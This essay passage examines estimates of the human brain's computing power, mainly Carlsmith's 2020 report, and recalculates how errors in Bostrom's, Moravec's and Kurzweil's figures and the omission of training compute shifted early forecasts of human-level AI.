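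Other researchers have questioned whether people process information at one fixed rate. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) noted that the evidence for a constant rate came from simple choices, such as which button to press. They had people follow a moving target and separated the predictable part of the movement from the corrections people made to surprises. The rate of correction rose as the task got harder. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) measured a narrower ability, selecting which information to process, and found a limit of only 3 to 4 bits per second.

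Even if 10 bits per second is right for deliberate behaviour, it can't serve as an estimate of the brain's computing power. Someone who treated bits as operations would get 10 operations per second from behaviour, while Bostrom's count gives 10^17 for the same brain. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single cortical neuron carries as much information per second as the whole person produces.

Zheng and Meister think the low rate makes the brain's large number of neurons puzzling. One realistic simulation of a circuit that makes simple decisions has only 2,000 neurons. The image-recognition network AlexNet has 650,000 artificial ones, and a fruit fly flies, navigates and courts with fewer than 200,000 real ones. AlexNet is a weak comparison because an artificial neuron is much simpler than a real one, but the fly is a stronger one. Their tentative explanation is that people constantly switch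 between small tasks (making tea involves 45) and that the brain needs many neurons to reroute information each time.

Their figure is more informative about memory. They multiply 10^14 synapses by 5 bits each, citing Bartol and colleagues, and get a capacity of roughly 50 terabytes. A person who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. The genome could add at most another 0.8 gigabytes. Even at a thousand times that rate, a lifetime's learning would fill less than a tenth of the capacity.

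People might also learn a great deal unconsciously, which a rate based on deliberate tasks would miss. Zheng and Meister respond with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The stripes reduced the range of angles the kittens saw from 180 degrees to about 40, and learning that restriction perfectly takes only log2(180/40) ≈ 2 bits. The example favors their argument because it involves a single simple fact about the world, but they know of no convincing account of how unconscious learning could supply terabytes. A machine may therefore need much less memory than a count of synapses suggests, unless the brain's way of learning depends on having so much spare capacity.

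## Carlsmith's 2020 estimate and the complexity of single neurons

The early estimates differed most on how much computing one synaptic event represents, and Carlsmith spent much of his report on that question. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists. The project began when Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic, suggested some ways to estimate the brain's computing power.

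Carlsmith looked for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough for every task the brain can perform. He judged a machine only by its outputs, so it could reach them in any way it liked. He tried four methods:

| Method | How it works | Result (FLOP/s) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Add up the computing needed to model neurons and synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 | Most |
| Functional | Scale up a program that does the job of one brain region | 10^12 to 10^20 | Less, as a weak check |
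| Limit | Divide the brain's power by the physical minimum cost of erasing a bit | 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 | Taken seriously as a ceiling, though not airtight |
| Communication | Compare the brain's signalling capacity with a computer's | 10^14 or less, up to 3 × 10^17 | Little, because he had not vetted the inputs |

### Building the mechanistic range

The mechanistic method is based on the idea that a process inside a cell affects behaviour only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A program that reproduces those signals can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. Carlsmith therefore estimated the computation needed to model what happens at synapses, what determines whether a neuron fires, and how both change with learning.

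His budget for synapses is

(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The low figure of 1 FLOP covers a single addition, in which the program adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage when a spike arrives. Artificial networks also multiply, because their units send graded values rather than all-or-nothing spikes. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, given 4.7 bits for a synapse's strength and 6 or 7 for a neuron's voltage.

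The high figure includes an allowance for how the signal changes over time. The channels that open at a synapse close gradually, so the effect of a spike rises and fades over some milliseconds. Sarpeshkar, the engineer who estimated the retina's weight at 0.4 grams, allowed 40 FLOP for this. Carlsmith raised the allowance to 100 to cover anything else he might have missed, including any complicated ways the brain uses unreliable transmission.

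Although there are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, firing decisions can still add substantially to the brain's total computation, because a program may have to update each neuron hundreds or thousands of times per second, whether or not any spikes arrive. The amount depends on the neuron model. A typical unit in an artificial network adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. At one such operation every 10 milliseconds, 10^11 neurons need 10^13 FLOP/s. A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing patterns seen in real neurons, takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. With the Hodgkin-Huxley model, the standard detailed model, the total is again about 10^17 FLOP/s.

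Carlsmith thought that last model was more complex than necessary, partly because simpler ones predict spikes fairly well. One of them reproduced 96 percent of a more detailed model's spikes to within 2 milliseconds. In tests against real cortical neurons, simple models predicted 60 to 82 percent of the predictable spikes. However, many of these tests are easier than they sound, because experimenters often inject current directly into the cell body of a neuron in a dish, which bypasses any complex processing in its branches.

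The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how the brain learns. In the simplest rules, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity on either side of it, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per change. Gradient descent, the usual way to train an artificial network, roughly doubles the computation needed to run it. A more elaborate scheme by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi, which might multiply the computation by anything from 2 to 30, gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't overwrite old ones. Other changes are so slow that they should add little. Adult mice, for example, replace only 3 to 5 percent of the spines in their cortex over two weeks. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP per synaptic event for learning and called it one of his largest uncertainties.

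Each of the three budgets tops out at 10^17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith didn't work them out independently, so their agreement is no evidence that 10^17 is right. He explains that he began with 1 FLOP per synaptic event and then noticed that an extra factor of 10 to 100 would cover various complications. He also ignored the factor of three from adding the three budgets together, since the inputs were too rough for it to matter.

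### Checks from vision and communication

For the functional method, Carlsmith looked at the retina and the visual cortex. The retina estimates, from Moravec's program to recent neural networks, vary so widely that they hardly constrain the answer. The visual cortex can be compared with networks trained to classify photographs, because these networks also predict the activity of neurons there. In the primary visual cortex of monkeys, one such network accounted for 51.6 percent of the variation that any model could explain. A network trained directly on the neurons' activity did no better, at 49.8 percent.

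Studies of hearing have found similar results. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* compares networks trained to recognise speech with neural recordings from squirrel monkeys. The networks' internal features predicted how many spikes occurred in periods as short as 20 milliseconds, and at some recording sites they accounted for essentially all of the explainable variation. These results suggest that a network can arrive at some of the brain's intermediate steps without modelling any cells, but they don't show that it does everything the brain region does.

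To get a figure for the brain from the visual networks, Carlsmith started with the image classifier EfficientNet-B2, at 10^10 FLOP/s. His middle case makes the network 100 times larger, to bring it up to human reliability, and supposes that its task takes up 1 percent of the visual cortex's capacity. If the visual cortex has 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, the whole brain comes to

(10^10 × 100) / (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s

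With other assumptions he got results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. He admitted that his largest allowance for human reliability, a factor of 1,000, was "pulled out of thin air". The share of the cortex is no more certain. Researchers recorded 307 neurons in the primary visual cortex, and the picture on the screen explained more than 15 percent of the variation in spiking for only about half of them. Carlsmith wondered whether asking for such a share made sense at all, and compared it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. He concluded only that the mechanistic range was probably not far too low.

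The communication method compares the brain with a graphics chip. Paul Christiano, another technical adviser, estimated that nerve fibres carry about 10^9 bytes per second over long distances in the brain and 10^11 over short ones. The $10,000 chip of 2020 moves about 300 times as much over long distances and about 10 times as much over short ones. If evolution produced a balance between moving and processing information similar to the one chip designers chose, the brain should do no more computing than the chip, which performs 10^14 FLOP/s.

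Comparing memory instead shifts the estimate in the opposite direction. Storing one byte for every synapse would take between 3,000 and 30,000 of those chips, which together would perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A forecaster can change the estimate by a factor of 10,000 by choosing which feature of the chip to compare.

### A ceiling from the cost of erasing bits

Merkle had divided the brain's power by the energy that a real nerve fibre uses. The limit method replaces that energy with the smallest amount that physics allows. When a computer erases a bit, two possible earlier states become one, and nobody can tell from the result which it was. The computer's own disorder falls, so that of its surroundings has to rise, which means releasing heat. Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer put forward in 1961, gives the minimum energy for each bit:

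k × T × ln 2 = (1.38 × 10^-23) × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature of the brain in kelvins. Carlsmith allowed the brain 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

This is more than three million times Merkle's ceiling of 2 × 10^15 synaptic events, because real neurons use far more energy than the minimum. Lennie's budget implies that one synaptic event uses as much energy as the minimum needed to erase nearly five million bits.

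Converting erased bits into FLOP requires an estimate of how many bits each operation erases. An ordinary 8-bit operation takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it erases at least 8 bits. At 8 bits per operation, a computer running on the brain's power could perform at most about 10^21 operations per second. Today's multiplier circuits also erase bits along the way, about 512 for each 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19.

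But the brain isn't built from such circuits. In principle, a machine can carry out any calculation while erasing almost nothing, if it keeps enough information to run each step backwards. A limit on erased bits therefore limits FLOP only if a basic useful step in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and one FLOP is enough to replace that step. Carlsmith found this plausible, and so did two physicists he consulted, Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel. Michael Frank, who works on computers that avoid erasing bits, thought some processes in the brain might come close to avoiding it too.

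The better arguments for the ceiling come from how much energy neurons waste. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit is close to kT, and a single cortical spike uses at least ten billion times kT. One molecule of ATP releases about 25 times kT. Christiano was confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the useful work of one FLOP, and the brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second. That gives a limit of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. As Carlsmith noted, this argument doesn't depend on Landauer's principle.

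Putting the methods together, Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He saw a less than 10 percent chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower figures.

### The case for a much higher figure

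The most serious challenge to the mechanistic range comes from dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its signals. Inputs interact in the dendrites on their way to the cell body, whereas a simple model only adds them up at the cell body. Dendrites contain voltage-sensitive channels and can produce local spikes. In one set of recordings from live animals, dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as cell bodies.

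Local spikes let one neuron do what usually takes a small network. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel tried to predict the firing rate of a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron, the main kind of excitatory cell in the cortex. As *Dendrites and Efficiency* recounts, they needed a two-layer network, with one layer for the branches and one for the cell body. It explained 94 percent of the variation in the firing rate, compared with 82 percent for a single-layer network.

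Human neurons may be even more complex. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that a modelled human cell can produce about 25 independent local spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat's. It also describes a human dendrite that responds to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. A single artificial unit that adds its inputs and applies a threshold can't reproduce this response.

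How much computing this adds depends on how the program handles inputs that are not firing. Amodei argued that the tree shape of a dendrite limits the added computing, because each input belongs to only one branch. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, an addition takes 1 FLOP, and calculating the response of a branch or of the whole neuron takes 10. A model without branches needs 1,010 FLOP per step. A model with ten branches of 100 inputs each needs 1,120, and even a separate branch for every input would add only about 11 times the original FLOP.

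That argument assumes the program adds up all 1,000 inputs at every step. Carlsmith's estimate counts an input only when a spike arrives, which happens about once per millisecond for a neuron with 1,000 synapses at 1 Hz each. The branches can therefore easily need more computation than the synapses. If all 10^11 neurons had 25 active sites, and each site took 10 FLOP every millisecond, the brain would need 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. This is much more than the simplest model gives, but still within Carlsmith's range.

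In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues fed random input through 1,278 synapses into a detailed computer model of one pyramidal neuron, then trained an artificial neural network to predict the model's output in every millisecond. The network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each. It explained 94.6 percent of the variation in the simulated neuron's voltage and distinguished nearly perfectly between milliseconds with a spike and those without.

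The difficulty came almost entirely from NMDA receptors. These open fully only when transmitter binds to them and the surrounding membrane is already active, so neighbouring inputs strengthen one another. When the team removed the NMDA currents from the model neuron, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units could imitate it.

Carlsmith worked out the cost of the large network for each simulated millisecond:

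- the first layer performs 1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million multiplications
- the other six perform 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million

The 35 is the number of time steps that each channel looks back over. Each multiplication comes with an addition, so the network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to imitate one neuron. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If imitating a neuron really requires this much computation, Carlsmith's upper figure of 10^17 is 20,000 times too low.

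Other features of the brain could also raise the figure. Neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than 10 microseconds. A program that performed one FLOP per synapse every millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, rising to 10^19 to 10^20 if it did so every 10 microseconds. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that learning might adjust the channels in a neuron's membrane as well as its synapses, and there are far more channels than synapses.

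Glia, the brain's other main class of cells, may compute too. In zebrafish, glia called astrocytes detect when the animal's efforts are failing and make it change its behaviour. A single human astrocyte may influence about two million synapses. Carlsmith doubted that glia would change the total much. They are about as numerous as neurons (textbooks used to say ten times as numerous), so they would roughly double the total if each took as much computation to model as a neuron. Each glial cell also uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron.

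Carlsmith had fewer arguments against counting electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells. A program may have to update these continuously. If it updated them every millisecond, they would take as much computation as ordinary synapses firing once per second, even if they were a thousand times rarer. He left them out mainly because neuroscientists treat them as minor.

Those who simulate brains in biological detail quote the highest figures. Blue Brain, a Swiss project that began in 2005, set out to model a small column of cortex in detail. In his October 2005 postscript, Bostrom scaled the computing power this required up to the whole brain and got about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, 200 times his upper figure from 1998. Henry Markram, who led the project, has given 10^18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation and 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s for one that follows the brain's molecules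 in real time.

### Simulating a cell and doing its job

Markram's two figures are more than eleven orders of magnitude apart because a simulator can always add detail. The main objection to the high estimates is that most of this detail may be irrelevant to the brain's computation. Carlsmith illustrated this with the graphics chip, which has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

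The same reply applies to Beniaguev and colleagues' network. Needing a supercomputer to predict a hurricane doesn't mean the hurricane can do a supercomputer's work. The team proposed settling the matter more directly by training a single living neuron to do something that normally takes a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that any neuron could do this.

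The size of their network also depends heavily on how they designed it. They described its complexity as an upper bound, because a much smaller network might do as well. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that their results hardly improve beyond four layers. But dropping the other three would save less than a fifth of the computing, because the first layer accounts for more than 60 percent of it. An imitation that needed much less computing would have to handle the synapses differently, for instance by skipping those where no spike has arrived.

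Time steps matter even more. The same paper describes its own four-layer network, which has 31 million adjustable numbers, compared with 9.2 million in Beniaguev and colleagues' network, mainly because it uses steps of 0.2 milliseconds. If the network uses each number once per step, it needs about 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s per neuron, or 3 × 10^22 for the brain. This exceeds even the highest ceiling from Landauer's principle. If the assumption behind that ceiling holds, such a network must compute more than the neuron it imitates.

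Noise gives another reason to doubt that every detail counts. In one large simulation, adding a single spike changed the firing of the whole network within half a second. Random events in a real brain constantly shift the timing of spikes, yet people still think and move normally, so their behaviour can't depend on the exact time of every spike. Several of the experts thought that noise must limit how much useful computing the brain does, but Carlsmith didn't try to calculate the limit. Any such calculation would have to allow for averaging, since a group of unreliable neurons can be precise together, which may be how owls achieve microsecond precision.

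Groups of neurons also behave more simply than we would expect from their size. The activity of a local network of thousands of neurons may vary along only about ten independent dimensions. In the stomach of crabs and lobsters, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that move the muscles, and researchers who simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit found that very different settings gave nearly the same rhythm. A program could probably produce such a rhythm without modelling neurons at all. If much of the brain is like this, even 10^13 FLOP/s could be more than enough.

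But Eve Marder, who has spent much of her career on the crab circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological details help it move smoothly between rhythms, which most models can't do. Researchers have had a wiring map of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, and still have no simulation that behaves like the worm in a wide range of situations. The obstacle seems to be that they don't know which details to include, rather than a lack of computing power.

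These replies are strong against Blue Brain's figure and the molecular ones, which measure the computing power needed to copy the brain. They are weaker against dendrites, because telling "either" from "both" is a useful operation, not just a by-product of chemistry. A modest allowance for dendrites seems justified, and Carlsmith's upper figure is high enough to include one.

### Which early errors remain

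The table compares Carlsmith's treatment of each input with that of the early authors.

| Input or assumption | Early estimates | Carlsmith | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | Up to 100 or 200 per second | 0.1 to 1 per second | Corrected |
| Unit of computing | Bits, instructions or "calculations" | FLOP | Corrected |
| Number of synapses | A single figure | 10^14 to 10^15 | Widened |
| Computing per synaptic event | 1 to 5 operations | 1 to 100 FLOP, and up to 100 more for learning | Widened |
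| Scaling up one region | 10^12 to 10^14 | 10^12 to 10^20 | Widened |
| Energy ceiling | 2 × 10^15 events | 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP | Raised, on a different basis |
| Simple models of neurons are enough | Assumed | Judged likely | Kept, with reasons |
| Silent synapses cost nothing | Implied by counting spikes | Stated openly | Kept |
| Memory | Less of a constraint than speed | Set aside | Kept |

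The clearest correction is to the firing rate, which early estimates set far too high, but Carlsmith may have taken it too far. He set his maximum at 1 Hz because Lennie's most generous assumptions gave 0.94 Hz, although the rodent recordings are consistent with a rate several times higher. He accepted that 10 Hz was possible and would add an order of magnitude to his upper figure, but he left it out of his range, which includes almost no rates above his best guess.

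His top figure is nevertheless the same as Bostrom's, although the reasoning behind it is almost entirely different. Carlsmith reached 10^17 with 10^15 synapses, one spike per second and 100 FLOP per spike, where Bostrom had used 5 × 10^14 synapses, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. Carlsmith lowered the firing rate by a factor of 100 and raised the computing per event by a factor of 20, and the rest of the difference comes from the number of synapses and from rounding. The change shows more clearly in his central figure of 10^15, which is a hundredth of Bostrom's upper estimate and ten times Moravec's 1998 estimate.

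The uncertainty in the new range is also distributed more sensibly. Of its four orders of magnitude, the number of synapses and the firing rate contribute one each, and biologists can measure both. The other two come from the FLOP per event, for which the early authors had simply picked a number. Carlsmith favored simple units, much as Bostrom had, but he first examined the evidence on both sides, and he said how sure he was.

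Carlsmith counted computation for synapses only when spikes arrive, but for neurons at every time step. This is the assumption most likely to cause trouble, and he acknowledged that it was "doing a lot of work". Some researchers do write simulations this way, which is reasonable. But if synapses also need updating at every step, even the simplest model would need at least as much computation as the top of his range.

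Carlsmith avoided one early mistake by giving no date for AI. He pointed out that computers in 2020 already reached the figures he found most plausible, but that this didn't mean human-level AI was near, because somebody would still have to create the software. His colleague Ajeya Cotra studied how much computing it would take to create that software, using his estimate as one input.

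## What each early error was worth in years

An error in the brain figure moves the hardware date by the number of doublings in the error times the doubling time. A figure that is 1,000 times too high adds about ten doublings, which makes the hardware date 10 years too late if computers double in speed every 12 months, or 15 years too late if they take 18 months. Bostrom used both doubling times in 1998, so they are a fair way to convert his errors into years.

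### The 1998 product, recomputed

Bostrom multiplied four numbers to get 2.5 × 10^17 operations per second. The table replaces them one at a time.

| Input | Bostrom | Corrected | Change in the product | Hardware date, 12-month doubling | Hardware date, 18-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^11 | 8.6 × 10^10 | Divide by 1.2 | 0.2 years earlier | 0.3 years earlier |
| Synapses per neuron | 5,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | Divide by 5, up to multiply by 2 | 2.3 years earlier to 1 year later | 3.5 years earlier to 1.5 years later |
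| Signals per synapse per second | 100 | 1 | Divide by 100 | 6.6 years earlier | 10 years earlier |
| Operations per signal | 5 | 1 | Divide by 5 | 2.3 years earlier | 3.5 years earlier |
| All four, keeping 5,000 synapses | 2.5 × 10^17 | 4.3 × 10^14 | Divide by 580 | 9.2 years earlier | 13.8 years earlier |

The neuron count comes from a 2009 study, cited by Carlsmith, that found about 86 billion neurons in the adult male brain. The number of synapses is still uncertain, partly because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay shortly after death. Bostrom's figure of 5,000 synapses per neuron is well within the modern range.

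The firing rate is the only input that measurements clearly contradict. The corrected value of 1 Hz is a compromise between energy budgets and electrode recordings. An average of 10 Hz would halve the shift in years, and 0.1 Hz would increase it by half. The change from five operations to one is a modeling choice, based on the simplest program, which does a single addition when a spike arrives.

With the corrected product, supercomputers reach the brain figure in early 2006 or early 2010, instead of 2015 or 2024. By the same conversion, Kurzweil's rate of 200 signals per second made his hardware date 8 to 11 years too late, and Merkle's rate of 10 Hz made a difference of 3 to 5 years. Moravec's retina estimate didn't use a firing rate.

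These corrections make the AI forecast worse. Anyone who had used the right firing rate and expected human-level AI to arrive with the hardware would have predicted it for 2006 or 2010, and it did not arrive in either year. Overestimating the brain's activity therefore cannot explain why AI came later than the hardware.

Bostrom's hardware forecasts held up. *Highlights* (2005), from TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year, lists Blue Gene/L in June 2005 at 1.37 × 10^14 FLOP/s, just past his lower figure. By TOP500's *November 2005* (2005) list, the machine had doubled in size and reached 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

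The American supercomputer Summit passed Bostrom's rounded upper figure in June 2018, with 1.2 × 10^17 floating-point operations per second (TOP500, 2018). Fugaku passed his unrounded figure in June 2020, with 4.2 × 10^17 (TOP500, 2020). From December 1997 to June 2020, the speed of the top machine doubled about every 15 months, midway between the two doubling times Bostrom assumed.

Like Moravec, Bostrom blamed slow computers for AI's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s, and argued that human-equivalent hardware would remove the cause. Blue Gene/L reached his lower estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005. Slow computers may well have been enough to make the early projects fail, but that doesn't mean they were the only obstacle.

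### Whether complex neurons change the answer

If the early estimates of the brain's computing power were too low, that could explain the delay, because sufficient hardware would have arrived later than those estimates implied. The best candidate for such an error is underestimating the complexity of single neurons.

The correction would have to be large, because at one spike per second a program would need about 580 FLOP for each synaptic event to get back to Bostrom's total. Carlsmith's highest allowances, 100 FLOP for signalling and 100 for learning, give 8.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about a third of that total. Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s puts the hardware date in 2007 or 2012. Even a program that updates every synapse each millisecond needs only one doubling of computing power beyond Bostrom's total, which adds 12 to 18 months to Bostrom's dates.

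Beniaguev and colleagues trained a network to imitate one neuron. Using such a network for every neuron in the brain would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which moves the hardware date to 2028 or 2043. The Chinese supercomputer LineShine, which TOP500 (2026) lists at 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, is about 900 times too slow. If this estimate is right, the early authors set the brain figure too low. But Carlsmith thought it unlikely that matching the brain takes that much computing power.

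There is also direct evidence that slow hardware wasn't the only thing holding AI back in 2005. AlexNet, which convinced many researchers to take up deep learning, appeared in September 2012. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used in AI, estimates that training it took 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. Blue Gene/L could have done that much arithmetic in 28 minutes at its benchmark speed of November 2005, or in two days at 1 percent of that speed. So a fast enough machine existed seven years before AlexNet, but nobody had the program, the training pictures and the use of the machine at the same time.

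### Running a mind and training one

The early hardware dates left out training, but the brain figure also gives a rough idea of how much computing that might take. A person of about 32 has lived for 10^9 seconds. With Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, that comes to

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

A machine that matches the brain's speed would therefore need 32 years to do a lifetime's computing. The next table shows how long the record-holding supercomputers would take at their benchmark speeds.

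| Machine | Date of ranking | Speed (FLOP/s) | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Gene/L | November 2005 | 2.8 × 10^14 | 113 years |
| Summit | June 2018 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 95 days |
| Fugaku | June 2020 | 4.2 × 10^17 | 28 days |
| LineShine | June 2026 | 2.2 × 10^18 | 5 days |

To finish training in 90 days, a computer has to perform 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 130 times the brain figure. That is seven more doublings, so leaving out training made the hardware date 7 to 10.5 years too early. If developers allow a year for training, the error is 5 to 7.5 years.

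The speed needed to fit a lifetime of learning into a 90-day training run happens to be close to Bostrom's upper figure for the brain. The firing rate he assumed made his date 6.6 to 10 years too late, and leaving out training made it too early by almost the same amount. His dates of 2015 and 2024 are therefore reasonable estimates of when a supercomputer could do such a run, although he wasn't trying to predict that.

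AI developers reached 10^24 FLOP in 2021. Epoch AI lists Google's language model FLAN at 2.0 × 10^24 in September of that year and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan at 1.0 × 10^24 in December. Google's PaLM followed in April 2022 with 2.5 × 10^24. These are estimates, but even if FLAN's is too high, the date moves by only a few months. The largest pre-2010 training run on the list, for a language model from June 2007, used 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, about 700,000 times less than a lifetime's computing.

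The omission of training therefore explains a good deal. In 2005 a supercomputer could perform as many operations per second as Moravec's estimate of the brain, but nobody could have trained a brain-sized system on anything like a lifetime of experience. General-purpose language systems became widely useful at about the time training runs reached this scale. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT in November 2022, took 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

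This match is weak evidence for the calculation, because a breakthrough in any year from 2017 to 2025 would have seemed to confirm it. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, gives lifetime totals of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. Training runs had passed the bottom of that range by 2017 and reached the top in February 2025, with xAI's Grok 3.

The calculation also assumes that a machine learns as efficiently as a person, who starts with a brain shaped by evolution. The same amount of computing can also produce very different abilities. According to Epoch AI, the first systems trained on more than 10^23 FLOP were DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, and they could only play Go. GPT-3, a language model that could write essays and simple programs, used 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020.

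### The fastest computer and the researcher's computer

Bostrom based his dates on the world's fastest supercomputer. In 1997 the American government ordered a $94 million machine, twice as fast as the record-holder, to test nuclear weapons. AI researchers had no computer that powerful. Bostrom quoted a passage in which Moravec described how AI funding had fallen as fast as the price of computing. Researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s, so their computing power stayed at about 1 MIPS for most of that time.

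By 1997 a personal computer ran at a little over 100 MIPS, or 10^8 instructions per second. The fastest supercomputer was about 15,000 times faster, or nearly 14 doublings. A researcher who relied on a personal computer was therefore 14 to 21 years behind. Bostrom allowed for a delay of up to ten years, which was too short unless funding rose.

The gap lasted longest in robotics. In 2004 Moravec noted that several supercomputers could perform more than 10^13 operations per second, but none was available for robotics. The company Seegrid was building self-navigating vehicles that ran on about 10^9 operations per second, which he compared to the brainpower of a guppy. His estimate for the human brain was 100,000 times higher, or another 17 to 25 years of progress. If that estimate is right, the difference between the fastest computers and those available to roboticists can account for most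 of the delay in robotics.

For the rest of AI, the gap closed much faster than Moore's law predicted. If training compute had doubled every 12 months from AlexNet's level, it would have reached 10^24 FLOP in 2033. If it had doubled every 18 months, it would have taken until 2044. Developers reached that level in 2021 because they spent far more money and used many more chips. Between AlexNet and FLAN, the compute used in the largest runs doubled about every five months.

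AI developers now use more computing than a leading supercomputer can easily provide. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 in 2025 with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, on 200,000 chips. LineShine, the supercomputer that kept first place in November 2026 according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), would need about seven years to do that much computing at its benchmark speed. This somewhat overstates the gap, because the benchmark requires high-precision arithmetic and AI training mostly uses faster, less precise operations. Still, a forecaster who relied on the supercomputer record would have overestimated AI researchers' hardware in 1997 and underestimated it by 2025.

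An error in the brain figure shifts the predicted date by more years when computing grows more slowly. The speed of the fastest supercomputer has doubled about every 30 months since 2020. At that pace, a hundredfold error moves the date by about 17 years. If computing doubles every five months, as it did for AI training between 2012 and 2021, the same error moves the date by less than three years.

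### Better algorithms and the missing neuroscience

A single brain figure also leaves out improvements in algorithms. Suppose that when computers reach the brain figure, the best program available needs 1,000 times the brain's computing power. If hardware doubles every 18 months and the program never improves, AI arrives 15 years after the hardware date. If researchers also halve the program's needs every 18 months, the delay is 7.5 years. With a program more efficient than the brain, AI could arrive before the hardware date.

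To see how much algorithms had contributed to progress in chess, Christiano commissioned tests comparing Fritz, which won the 1995 computer world championship, with a modern program. He concluded that with 20 years of software improvements, a team could have won in 1995 using about a fiftieth of the champion's computing power, a gain worth 5.6 to 8.5 years of hardware progress. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by much more than a factor of 1,000, a gain worth more than 10 to 15 years of progress.

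That makes hardware look more important, but Christiano pointed out that the answer depends on the level of play. Software matters far more for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old programs gain so little from extra computing that no practical amount would be enough. Forecasts of human-level AI have the same problem. In 2005 nobody knew of a program that could match a person at any speed, so nobody could measure how inefficient the available programs were.

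Bostrom expected neuroscience to fill this gap by about 2012, which also undermines his earliest hardware date. His lower figure depends on replacing groups of 1,000 neurons with something simpler, and he wrote that programmers might know how to do this by 2004 to 2008, when the hardware for that figure would be available. But by his own forecast for neuroscience, AI could not arrive by this route before 2012, four to eight years later.

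Neuroscience did not supply the software by then. The useful program in 2012 was AlexNet, which researchers at the University of Toronto trained by backpropagation, the method Bostrom had thought would not scale. Nobody built a mind by copying the brain's learning rules because neuroscientists had not worked them out. That gap can't be converted into a number of doublings, because no measured trend showed how quickly neuroscientists were approaching the goal. It also mattered less once engineers found a way to train large networks without those rules.

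### Yudkowsky's objection and Shulman's reply

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argued that the early forecasts failed because they used one known quantity to predict something that depends on three. The date of AI depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. In symbols, AI arrives in the first year t for which

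C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

where C is the available computing, K is knowledge and R is the computing required by people who know that much. Early forecasters had a good graph of C. They had no graph of K, knew almost nothing about R, and put the brain figure in place of R(K(t)) as if it were a constant.

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a joke law that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end, because the IQ needed today is unknown.

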